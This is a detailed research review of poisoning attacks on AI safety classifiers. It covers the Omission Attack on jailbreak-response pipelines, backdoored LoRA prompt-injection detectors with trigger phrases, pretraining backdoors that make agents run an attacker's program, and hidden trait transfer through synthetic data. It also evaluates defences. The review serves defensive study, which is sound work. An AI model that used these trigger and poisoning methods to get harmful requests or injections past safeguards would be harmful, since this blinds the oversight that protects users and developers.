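Huang and colleagues solved this with their Omission Attack. The attacker takes harmless requests that contain some concept, such as Harry Potter, removes the concept, and injects the remaining text. The classifier then trains on data in which ordinary requests that lack the concept are labelled "unsafe", while similar requests that include it are labelled "safe".

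In a group of 100 requests with nearly the same wording, 40 might come from the harmless data and contain a certain phrase, while the other 60 come from the attacker, who has removed the phrase. Every request with the phrase is then labeled safe and every request without it is labeled unsafe, so the phrase is the best available clue to the label. If the classifier also applies that clue outside the group, adding the phrase to a harmful request will lower its score.

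These counts can't be the whole explanation, because no more than three of the harmless training conversations mentioned Harry Potter, and another effective trigger phrase appeared only eight times. The researchers hypothesize that the classifier is also influenced by its pretraining, where these concepts appeared mostly in innocent text. They haven't tested this directly, for example with an invented concept that was absent from the base model's training data.

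They did look for the effect inside the classifier. At each layer, they averaged the internal activations for a set of unsafe requests, did the same for a set of safe ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

d = average(h_unsafe) − average(h_safe)

The result, d, points from "safe" towards "unsafe". The researchers then measured how far a new request's activations h lay in that direction, using (h · d) / ‖d‖. Harmful requests scored high from about the 30th layer on. Adding the trigger to them made the scores drop sharply towards those of harmless requests, while adding random text of the same length hardly changed them. So the backdoor changes how the model represents a request well before it writes its answer.

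### How many harmful requests got through

The researchers tried three concepts, with 1% of the training set poisoned each time. They tested the backdoors on 100 plainly worded harmful requests and on 150 jailbreaks from each family. These were the false negative rates once they had added the trigger:

| Concept missing from the unsafe examples | Trigger added in the test | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
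|---|---|---|---|
| Help with AI art tools | The phrase that the attack removed | 96% | See below |
| Help with AI art tools | A new phrase about a different tool | 98% | See below |
| Human-like writing style | A short phrase | 73% | 22–66% for PAIR and Crescendo, 0% for Cipher |
| Human-like writing style | A longer paraphrase | 98% | 41–67% across all three families |
| Harry Potter | References to the characters | 87% | 55% for PAIR |

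The researchers repeated the attack for the art tools, this time hiding the poison in Cipher jailbreaks instead of PAIR ones. The original phrase then worked on 91% of plain requests and 74% of PAIR jailbreaks. The new phrase worked on 89% of plain requests, 66% of PAIR jailbreaks, 50% of Cipher jailbreaks and 18% of Crescendo jailbreaks.

A classifier retrained on clean data missed only 6% of the plain requests with Harry Potter references and none of the PAIR jailbreaks, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the effect. The backdoor also persisted even though the clean training examples included variants from all three jailbreak families, which should have worked against it. The poisoned classifier caught at least 90% of each family in validation but missed many jailbreaks of the same kinds when they contained the trigger.

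Even a developer who learned the exact trigger and blocked it would miss paraphrases that never appeared in training. Some of these paraphrases worked better than the original trigger.

Huang and colleagues think the classifier learned the concepts, not just the words. It missed only 15% of PAIR jailbreaks when they scattered Harry Potter names through them, but 55% when an LLM rewrote the jailbreaks to fit that fictional world. However, it missed 87% of plain requests when they added one sentence that contained little besides character names, so how much context the backdoor needs seems to depend on the request.

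The jailbreak column probably matters more in practice, because jailbreaks are written to overcome the LLM's own refusal training. A plainly worded harmful request that passes the classifier still reaches an LLM trained to refuse it. For the two phrase-based concepts, the researchers also repeated the trigger throughout each jailbreak, which would look strange to anyone who read it.

The researchers then skipped the pipeline and put the altered examples directly into the training set, as a dishonest employee or data supplier could. For the art tools, Llama Guard 4 missed 94% to 100% of the jailbreaks but only 62% to 63% of the plain requests.

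The same test on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, also produced large increases in missed attacks. But when the poison had to pass through the variant-writing step, the effect was weaker and appeared only for Crescendo. Both classifiers can therefore learn from absent concepts, but the complete attack has worked well only on Llama Guard 4.

### Screening the collected jailbreaks

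Huang and colleagues first tested a defence in which an LLM checked each collected jailbreak for an injection. They gave it 300 clean PAIR jailbreaks and 18 poisoned ones for each of seven versions of the attack. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Its miss rate was highest for the attack against coding requests (24.1%) and the multiple-choice attack (18.5%).

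The screen makes the attack harder even though it misses 10.3% of poisoned jailbreaks. If an attacker submits 18, about two get through and supply six or seven training examples, roughly 0.1% of the set. To get 18 through, the attacker would have to submit about 175. The screen would catch more than 150 of those, and a developer who found that many would presumably stop and investigate. The paper doesn't report whether a handful of poisoned examples is enough to cause harm.

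Throwing out a flagged jailbreak is safer than repairing it. When the researchers tried to cut the injection out of the jailbreaks they had caught, 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the injection. Throwing out flagged jailbreaks also removes 3.8% of the clean ones, about 11 in 300, which someone could read by hand.

A developer could also check the variants after the LLM has written them. Huang and colleagues mention this but give no results for it. It looks promising because the injected text in both kinds of attack is harmless, while a real variant should contain a harmful request. But jailbreaks are written to hide their purpose, and the judge that the researchers used on collected jailbreaks failed to flag 10% of the clean PAIR ones as harmful. A similar check on variants might discard about the same share of good training data, which seems a small loss when an LLM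 can easily write thousands more.

Limiting the number of variants from each source would also help, much as Bursztein recommended limits on each reporter at Gmail. If no person, account or forum post could supply more than a few variants, one poisoned jailbreak could not produce 1,000.

### A variant writer that resists injection

The second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The researchers repeated the whole attack on professional law questions. SecAlign ignored the injection, and the false positive rate on those questions fell from 98% to 0%.

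Huang and colleagues suggest that a specialised model would probably write worse variants than a leading general one. This is less worrying because Peng and colleagues got their main results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and found that the number of variants made far more difference than the choice of model.

However, this was one experiment on one subject, and it covered only the first kind of attack. SecAlign would probably stop the Omission Attack, which wasn't tested, since that attack also needs the variant writer to follow an injection. Attacks without an injection were much weaker. When the researchers only worked a product's name into their jailbreaks, the classifier blocked between 6% and 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the product.

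The researchers don't think either defence would withstand an attacker who adapted to it. They used fixed injections written by hand, and argue that an adaptive attacker would do much better. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested stronger attacks against a range of defences, including SecAlign. They say the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences whose developers had reported almost complete protection.

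That is a good reason not to rely on SecAlign alone. But attackers usually find such injections by trial and error, and here they would get very little feedback. They can't see the variants, and may wait days for a new classifier to learn whether an injection worked. If the developer uses a public model to write variants, attackers can practise on their own copy. Keeping the choice of model and its instructions secret removes much of that advantage, though an injection that works on several public models might still work on a private one.

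### Is there a three-way tradeoff?

In their closing impact statement, Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid response system cannot have fast adaptation to new threats, strong generalisation and resistance to manipulated training data all at once. They offer no proof, and their own results are evidence against so strong a claim. With SecAlign, the attack on law questions failed completely even though the pipeline was still automatic. In the workshop version, they concluded from this that the vulnerability is "not inevitable", a phrase that doesn't appear in the later paper.

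Developers can probably check new training data for poisoning and still respond quickly to jailbreaks. In Anthropic's test, training and evaluation took less than three hours, while its first tier allows one to ten days. Other steps presumably take up much of that time, and developers could check the data during them. Reading 900 jailbreaks at a minute each would take 15 hours, which two people could finish in a day. A developer facing a very dangerous jailbreak might not want to wait even that long, but it could release a quick fix at once and replace it a few days later with a classifier trained on checked data.

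Generalisation is harder to reconcile with resistance to poisoning. Rapid Response is useful because the classifier learns a pattern from a few examples and applies it to jailbreaks it has never seen. The Omission Attack exploits the same ability, which is why a paraphrase can activate the backdoor. A classifier that only memorised its training examples would probably resist the attack, but it would be useless against new jailbreaks. Developers can't easily train away the ability to generalise, so they have to keep poisoned examples out of the data.

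### How closely the experiment resembles a real product

The experiment's small training set favoured the attacker. It had only 6,000 examples, against about 1.26 million records for HaloGuard. Sixty poisoned examples made up 1% of the smaller set but would be about 0.005% of the larger one, and the experiments don't show whether they would still work there. Poisoning 1% of the data is more realistic if a company fine-tunes an existing classifier on a small batch of new data, as Huang and colleagues did.

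The attacker also knew that the harmless examples came from WildChat, a public dataset, and the researchers drew on it for both kinds of attack. In the attacks on product names, requests written in the style of WildChat kept the damage narrow because the name was the main difference between the safe and unsafe examples. When the researchers used unrelated requests instead, the attack targeting the name ChatGPT also made the detector block 48% of requests about Claude. Keeping the harmless examples private would make it harder for attackers to hide their poisoning.

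Llama Guard 4 read only the request in these tests. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the request and the answer together, so a trigger in the request might have less effect when the answer is harmful. The experiment didn't test that design or the slower monitoring Anthropic runs afterwards.

In other ways the experiment may understate the risk, because the injections were simple and the attacker had only one attempt. A real attacker could submit jailbreaks for months, learn from each new version of the classifier and try again. Huang and colleagues warned the organisations they thought the threat might directly affect, and got approval before they published.

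## A prompt-injection detector published with a hidden trigger

In the two previous cases, attackers had to get their data into a classifier that someone else was training. An attacker who trains and publishes a classifier has an easier job, because they choose all of the training data and settings. Developers often download ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload models and datasets.

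Many of these downloads are prompt-injection detectors, which label each text as an injection or as harmless before the main LLM acts on it. The software company deepset introduced an early one, along with its training data, in the guide *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*. Protect AI made a later one, whose page, *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2024), showed 19,850 downloads in a month. Storey and McCardle fine-tuned Protect AI's detector on deepset's data to make the one described in *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* (2026).

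Someone who downloads a detector can read its weights and try it out, but usually can't check what data the publisher trained it on. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how a dishonest publisher could exploit this. The attacker trains a detector with a backdoor and uploads it with an honest-looking description. Anyone who knows the trigger, whether a user of a product or the author of a web page that its LLM will read, can then get injections past every product that uses the detector. A digital signature on the file wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the file came from the attacker.

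### How an adapter changes a model

Lelle's detector is an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model's weights. Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). An LLM consists mostly of large matrices of weights. In the original model, a matrix W₀ turns a list of numbers x into a new list, W₀·x. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second term:

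h = W₀·x + (α/r)·B·A·x

A and B are thin matrices. A reduces x to r numbers, where r is called the rank, and B expands them back to full length. The constant α sets how strongly the update counts. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training adjusts only A and B. After training, a developer can add the scaled product of B and A to W₀ and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as it did without the adapter.

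Lelle used rank-16 adapters with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model passes lists of 1,536 numbers between layers, according to *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). A 1,536 by 1,536 matrix has 2,359,296 weights, and its adapter has 16 × (1,536 + 1,536) = 49,152, or about 2% as many. For the model's largest matrices, which are 1,536 by 8,960, the adapter has 1.2% as many weights.

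Lelle wanted to test the assumption that such a small update leaves little room for a backdoor. *LoRATK* (2024) had already examined backdoors in shared adapters, although Lelle writes that nobody had made a dedicated study of them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the LoRATK attack merges a backdoored adapter with a useful one so that the result keeps both the backdoor and the useful ability. Lelle's study adds a careful count of how many poisoned examples it takes to corrupt a safeguard classifier.

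### From 10 poisoned examples to 25

The clean data came from deepset's public collection of 662 prompts, with 546 for training and 116 for testing, 60 of which are injections. To poison the training set, Lelle copied some of its injections at random, put the trigger, a short citation of an internet standard, in front of each copy, labelled the copies "harmless" and added them to the set.

The original injections stayed in the training set with their correct labels. The training set therefore contained two versions of each injection, the original and a copy with the trigger that was labelled as harmless, and only the trigger could explain the different labels. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, so each example appeared five or six times.

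The attack success rate here is the share of the 60 test injections that the detector labelled harmless once Lelle had put the trigger in front of them. One run at each level of poisoning gave these results:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
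| 50 | 100% | 94.8% |

Ten poisoned examples had no effect, since one prompt in 60 (1.7%) got through, the same as with no poisoning. Twenty-five were enough to get all 60 injections through. They made up 4.4% of the enlarged training set, although the paper reports 4.2%.

Lelle then trained 30 more adapters, three at each level from 15 to 24, to see what happens in between. The three at each level used different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

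| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Mean accuracy on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 96.6% |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 | 95.1% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 95.7% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 96.3% |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 | 95.1% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 | 95.7% |
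| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 95.7% |

The backdoor grows stronger over a fairly narrow range, and in the middle of that range its strength depends a lot on chance. Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of injections, some of which seem to work better as poison than others. That may be right, but each seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the experiment can't separate the three causes.

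### Why the accuracy test reveals nothing

A careful developer would test a downloaded detector on labelled prompts before using it. In the first table, the clean adapter and the one with 25 poisoned examples performed equally well on such a test. Each labelled 111 of the 116 prompts correctly, catching 55 of the 60 injections and wrongly flagging nothing. With the trigger added, the clean adapter missed one injection and the poisoned one missed all 60.

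The test prompts don't contain the trigger, and a bigger test set from the same source wouldn't either. Even if one injection in the test set contained the trigger, the poisoned detector's accuracy would fall only from 95.7% to 94.8%, which is well within the variation between clean adapters.

For the same reason, an attacker can publish the detector's true accuracy. Someone comparing detectors by score would have no reason to avoid the poisoned one. The attacker could also train several versions and upload the one with the best combination of accuracy and backdoor reliability.

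### What the backdoor responds to

Lelle next tried 42 different phrases in front of the test injections, to find out what the detector had learned to treat as the trigger. The expectation was that it would learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. With 50 poisoned examples, the results were much more specific:

| Phrase in front of the injection | Attack success rate |
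|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| A different internet standard, with a section number | 96% |
| An internet standard without a section number | 90% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 17% |
| Another technical authority, without a section number | 18% |
| A legal citation in a similar format | 5% |
| Random rare words | 3% |

The section number hardly mattered because the detector had learned to respond to the abbreviation that introduces every citation of an internet standard. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, since the backdoor depends on a single token. It developed gradually. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and citations of other internet standards worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%.

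Blocking the exact trigger would therefore not be enough, as with the paraphrases that Huang and colleagues tested. Finding an unknown trigger is harder, because a developer can't rely on trying a few examples of each broad category of text. For example, a developer who tested "technical citations" with only the other authorities would have seen a success rate of 17% or 18% and might have dismissed it.

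Lelle writes that such a tester "misses the backdoor entirely", which is too strong. The clean adapter let none of these injections through, so 17% would look suspicious to anyone who had a clean adapter for comparison. Lelle's own detection method relies on such differences.

### Other models, ranks and triggers

Lelle repeated the attack with a larger Qwen model, with Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, at two other ranks and with a second trigger. Apart from the change named in each row, the training recipe stayed the same.

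| What changed | Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate, three seeds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 26% | 3–58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 85% | 75–98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 96% | 92–100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 71% | 27–97% |
| Rank 8 | 25 | 53% | 52–55% |
| Rank 32 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Second trigger | 25 | 79% | 67–90% |

The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. The paper's summary of results gives a 58% success rate with only five examples, but that was the best of three runs, and the average was 26%. The attack became reliable with 15 examples on the 7B model and 23 on the 1.5B model. A developer who chooses a larger detector for its accuracy should not expect it to be more resistant to backdoors.

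The same training data produced a different backdoor in Llama. In the two adapters where the attack worked well, the model ignored the abbreviation and responded to the very common word that opens the trigger phrase. Phrases beginning with that word, or with its letters, triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Even nonsense worked if its first word began with the same letters, because Llama splits that word into pieces and the first piece is the same token. The same word in capitals had almost no effect.

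Lelle can't explain why the two models ended up with different trigger tokens. This unpredictability makes triggers harder to guess, since even someone who knew the trigger phrase wouldn't know which other phrases activate the backdoor. But a common word is a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because ordinary injections that begin with it would also get past the detector, and the developer might notice.

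Ordinary accuracy on Llama fell from 98% to about 95%, a difference of three or four test prompts. A developer without a clean adapter for comparison would have seen only a respectable score.

Rank 8 halved the attack's success without reducing accuracy. This does little to protect someone who downloads an adapter, because the publisher chooses the rank and can add more poisoned examples if the attack is weak. It could help a developer who trains an adapter on other people's data, but Lelle tested rank 8 only with 0 and 25 poisoned examples.

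The second trigger was a longer sentence in ordinary English that claimed an administrator's authorisation. The backdoor still worked when Lelle changed the trigger's verb or the code at its end, but capital letters weakened it. Phrases from every other category worked at most 3% of the time. Lelle hypothesises that the model could rely on one rare token in the first trigger, but had to learn several words together in the second because it had no such token.

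### Probing the detector's behaviour

Lelle also built two methods for detecting a poisoned adapter. The behavioural method imitates an attacker guessing the trigger. It puts each of 21 phrases, called probes, in front of every test injection and records the share of injections that pass. With 60 injections, that takes 1,260 classifications, which a small model can do quickly.

Two numbers summarise the results, the mean pass rate over all the probes and the gap between the highest pass rate and that mean. A backdoor that responds to many probes raises the mean, while one that responds to only one or a few raises the gap. With 25 poisoned examples, the best probe got every injection through and the mean was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. The clean adapter's gap was 0.02.

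Lelle tested this on the 30 poisoned adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples and on four clean adapters. The usual measure of success is AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall is the share of poisoned adapters that the method flags, measured here at a threshold that flags none of the clean ones.

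| Probes | AUC of the gap | Recall of the gap | AUC of the mean | Recall of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the exact trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any internet standard | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

The tester only needs something close to the trigger. Even when the probes included no internet standards, the method caught every adapter with 20 or more poisoned examples, because the other technical citations had a slight triggering effect. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19.

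The backdoor with the second trigger had no such side effects. After Lelle removed every probe that resembled the trigger, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029, so the gap did not separate them. The mean caught two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold. The attacker knows which phrases testers usually try and can pick a trigger that resembles none of them.

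Four clean adapters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. Lelle put it at the highest of their scores, which guarantees no false positives among those four, but a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher. In the experiment with the second trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on the full set of probes, above the threshold of 0.025, so the gap test would have wrongly flagged it. Lelle doesn't comment on this in the paper.

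Lelle considers the paper's strongest result to be that the same thresholds worked on other models. The thresholds correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters tested this way. But each group had only one clean adapter, so these results provide very little evidence about false alarms. The probes also included phrases close to the trigger.

### Reading the weights

The second method needs no guesses about the trigger, because it never runs the model. Lelle's adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers. For each one, the method measures the size of the update:

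size = ‖B·A‖ / √(number of rows × number of columns)

The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing it by the square root of the number of entries gives a kind of average for how much each weight changed. The method then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes over the model.

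On the 1.5B model, this number separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones (AUC 1.000). It identified the six that at least one of the behavioural scores had missed when the probes didn't resemble the trigger. It takes less than a second to calculate.

However, the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean score, a gap about a third as large as the spread among the clean adapters. The score also may not measure the backdoor itself. Adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples scored above every clean one, although their backdoors didn't work. The adapter with ten scored higher than the average for those with 15, whose backdoors worked almost a third of the time. The method may be reacting to any set of examples with conflicting labels, in which case honest labelling mistakes could also cause false alarms.

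Another of Lelle's experiments points the same way. Poisoning enlarged the updates most in the "gate" matrices of the model's feed-forward blocks, but the backdoor depended more on the "down" matrices. When Lelle replaced the output of a poisoned adapter's down matrices in layers 18 to 21 with that of a clean one, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 3%, compared with 10% at best for the gate matrices.

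The weight method failed on the 7B model, where its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65 on 19 poisoned and four clean adapters. Changing the random seed moved the score far more than poisoning did. Poisoning had shifted the score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of one on the 7B model. The best of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

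On Llama, the original statistic also failed, but four others separated the adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence, as Lelle acknowledges, because the test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A meaningless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and the paper reports ten statistics for this test.

The thresholds also depend on rank. The threshold Lelle set at rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reached 100% accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But they trained a separate detector for each model on 500 labelled adapters, and they assumed the attacker would not try to evade detection.

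### How much the threshold matters in practice

The attacker in this study controlled the entire training run, so needing 25 poisoned examples rather than 10 would hardly have slowed them down. They could have used 50, or repeated the training until the backdoor worked. The threshold matters more for an attacker who can only add examples to a dataset that others use. Twenty-five prompts would be easy to contribute to a public collection, but Lelle used only one size of training set, so the results don't show whether a set ten times larger would need 25 poisoned examples, 250 or some number in between.

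HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) lists the dataset under "Use With Caution" because most of its injections try to provoke politically biased speech. Injections that aim to steal data or misuse tools could be easier or harder to hide behind a trigger. The test set has only 60 injections, so each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points, and small differences between adapters mean little.

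Lelle's detector also differs from the popular ones by Protect AI and by Storey and McCardle, which are complete small models of around 0.2 billion parameters rather than adapters. An attacker could presumably poison the training of such a model in the same way, but Lelle didn't test this. Lelle made all the poisoned adapters in the study and doesn't report finding a malicious detector on a public hub.

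To use the weight method, a developer needs several clean adapters for comparison, trained on the same base model, at the same rank and for the same task. Anyone who has those already has a working detector and doesn't need to download one. Training one is easy for a task this small. Storey and McCardle fine-tuned theirs in 56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and deepset encourages developers to replace its harmless prompts with their own and train again. Training their own detector removes the risk of a dishonest publisher, provided developers start from a base model they trust and check the training data, which has 546 prompts and could be read in an afternoon.

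## Poison inherited from the base model or from synthetic data

A developer who trains their own classifier on data they have checked still relies on the base model. If the data is synthetic, as HaloGuard's was, the developer also relies on the model that generated it. Someone who poisons either model could corrupt the classifier without directly altering the developer's dataset.

Nearly all the research on this risk studies attacks on general LLMs rather than on safeguard classifiers. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a safeguard classifier built from a backdoored base model mislabels harmful requests. Each result's relevance to a classifier's developer therefore depends on what the attacked model had to learn.

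### Why 250 documents can be enough

LLM developers pretrain their models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

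The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The payload in this main test was harmless. A poisoned model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

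A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them had 420,000. The share of the training data is that number divided by the size of the training set:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
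| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The attack works about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the poisoned share of the training data is almost 22 times smaller for the largest. Under the older assumption, an attacker would have to publish over 150,000 documents to poison the largest model. The number of poisoned documents needed may not be exactly constant, because the researchers tried only three values. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 and could rise with model size within that range.

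Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning during fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API.

The fine-tuning test more closely resembles a safeguard classifier because the model had to treat the same harmful request differently when it contained the trigger. If classifiers follow this pattern, Lelle's threshold of about 25 poisoned prompts might not rise much in a larger dataset, and HaloGuard's 1.26 million records would protect it less than one would expect from the tiny percentages. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't train any model to output safety labels.

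### Do harder behaviours need more poison?

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more poison, and whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a base model into a product. In a side experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

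In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run an attacker's program.

The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

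They also tested the rare-character trigger with much less poison. In a single series of runs, the success rate fell from 20% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. The harder behaviour can therefore survive clean training, but it appeared only rarely even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Labelling a request "safe" is simpler than writing a working command, so a backdoored classifier might need fewer documents than this agent did, but nobody has measured how many.

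Three other findings matter to anyone choosing a base model:

- The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining and emerged only when fine-tuning taught the model the chat format. Testing a base model before fine-tuning could therefore miss it.
- The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so benchmark scores gave no warning.
- Ordinary prose that stated the rule worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, with success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% for the file-path trigger. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

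Filtering by content may be harder still. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) optimised texts so that training on them would push a model towards a secret response that appeared nowhere in the data. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. However, the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, the response was only a few random tokens, and the attacker had to know the model's architecture and tokenizer.

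### What survives when a base model becomes a classifier

The most relevant evidence comes from *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) when the input had a certain length. After fine-tuning on clean data to classify news articles by topic, the model was almost as accurate as a classifier built from a clean base model (91.55% against 91.68%), but the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

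That backdoor made the model write something other than a label, which could be as useful to the attacker as a wrong label. If a trigger made Llama Guard 3 write gibberish, its score (the probability of "unsafe" as the first token) would probably fall close to zero, and the product would let the request through. Even the harmless payload that Souly and colleagues used could therefore disable a safeguard, if it survived the classifier's fine-tuning. Operators can guard against this by blocking any request for which "safe" and "unsafe" have a low combined probability.

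Other backdoors have been more persistent. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned 25% to 50% of the data used to train two agents. After further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for one agent and 100% for the other. These poisoning rates are very high, so a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents might be much easier to remove.

An attacker can also design a backdoor that stays dormant in the published weights and activates only after a developer fine-tunes the model for a task. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one in an image model. The attacker has to anticipate the task, which would not be difficult for safety classification. Such attacks may be relevant to classifiers that read images, such as Llama Guard 4, but the experiment did not include a safeguard classifier.

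### How a trait can pass through unrelated text

A generator can affect a model trained on its output even when that output looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model, such as a fondness for owls, by training on unrelated text the teacher wrote, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that much of the transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the few places where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens.

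In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer worked only when teacher and student had the same base model. They proposed that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so copying the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, training Alibaba's Qwen on number lists from OLMo, an open model from another developer, or OLMo on lists from Qwen, raised no animal preference by more than 1.3 percentage points.

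A larger study found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number lists and compared each with control students. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

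In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made the transfer work much better between unrelated models. They replaced the number lists with answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They gave the teacher hidden instructions to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to keep its answers short. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for the target, or in which an LLM judge found any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked short and ordinary, such as a temperature conversion.

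Each student model answered 50 wordings of a question about its favourite thing of some kind, and the score was how often it named the target. Answers written by Google's Gemma 3 transferred the preference to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and to OLMo. Models trained on clean answers hardly ever named the target.

The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining, so a student model can pick up faint traces of another company's model in the text. This explanation fits the findings that open-ended prompts transferred the preference better than prompts with one right answer, and that rewording the answers didn't remove it. But they haven't identified which features carry the preference.

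### The 11 defences against Phantom Transfer

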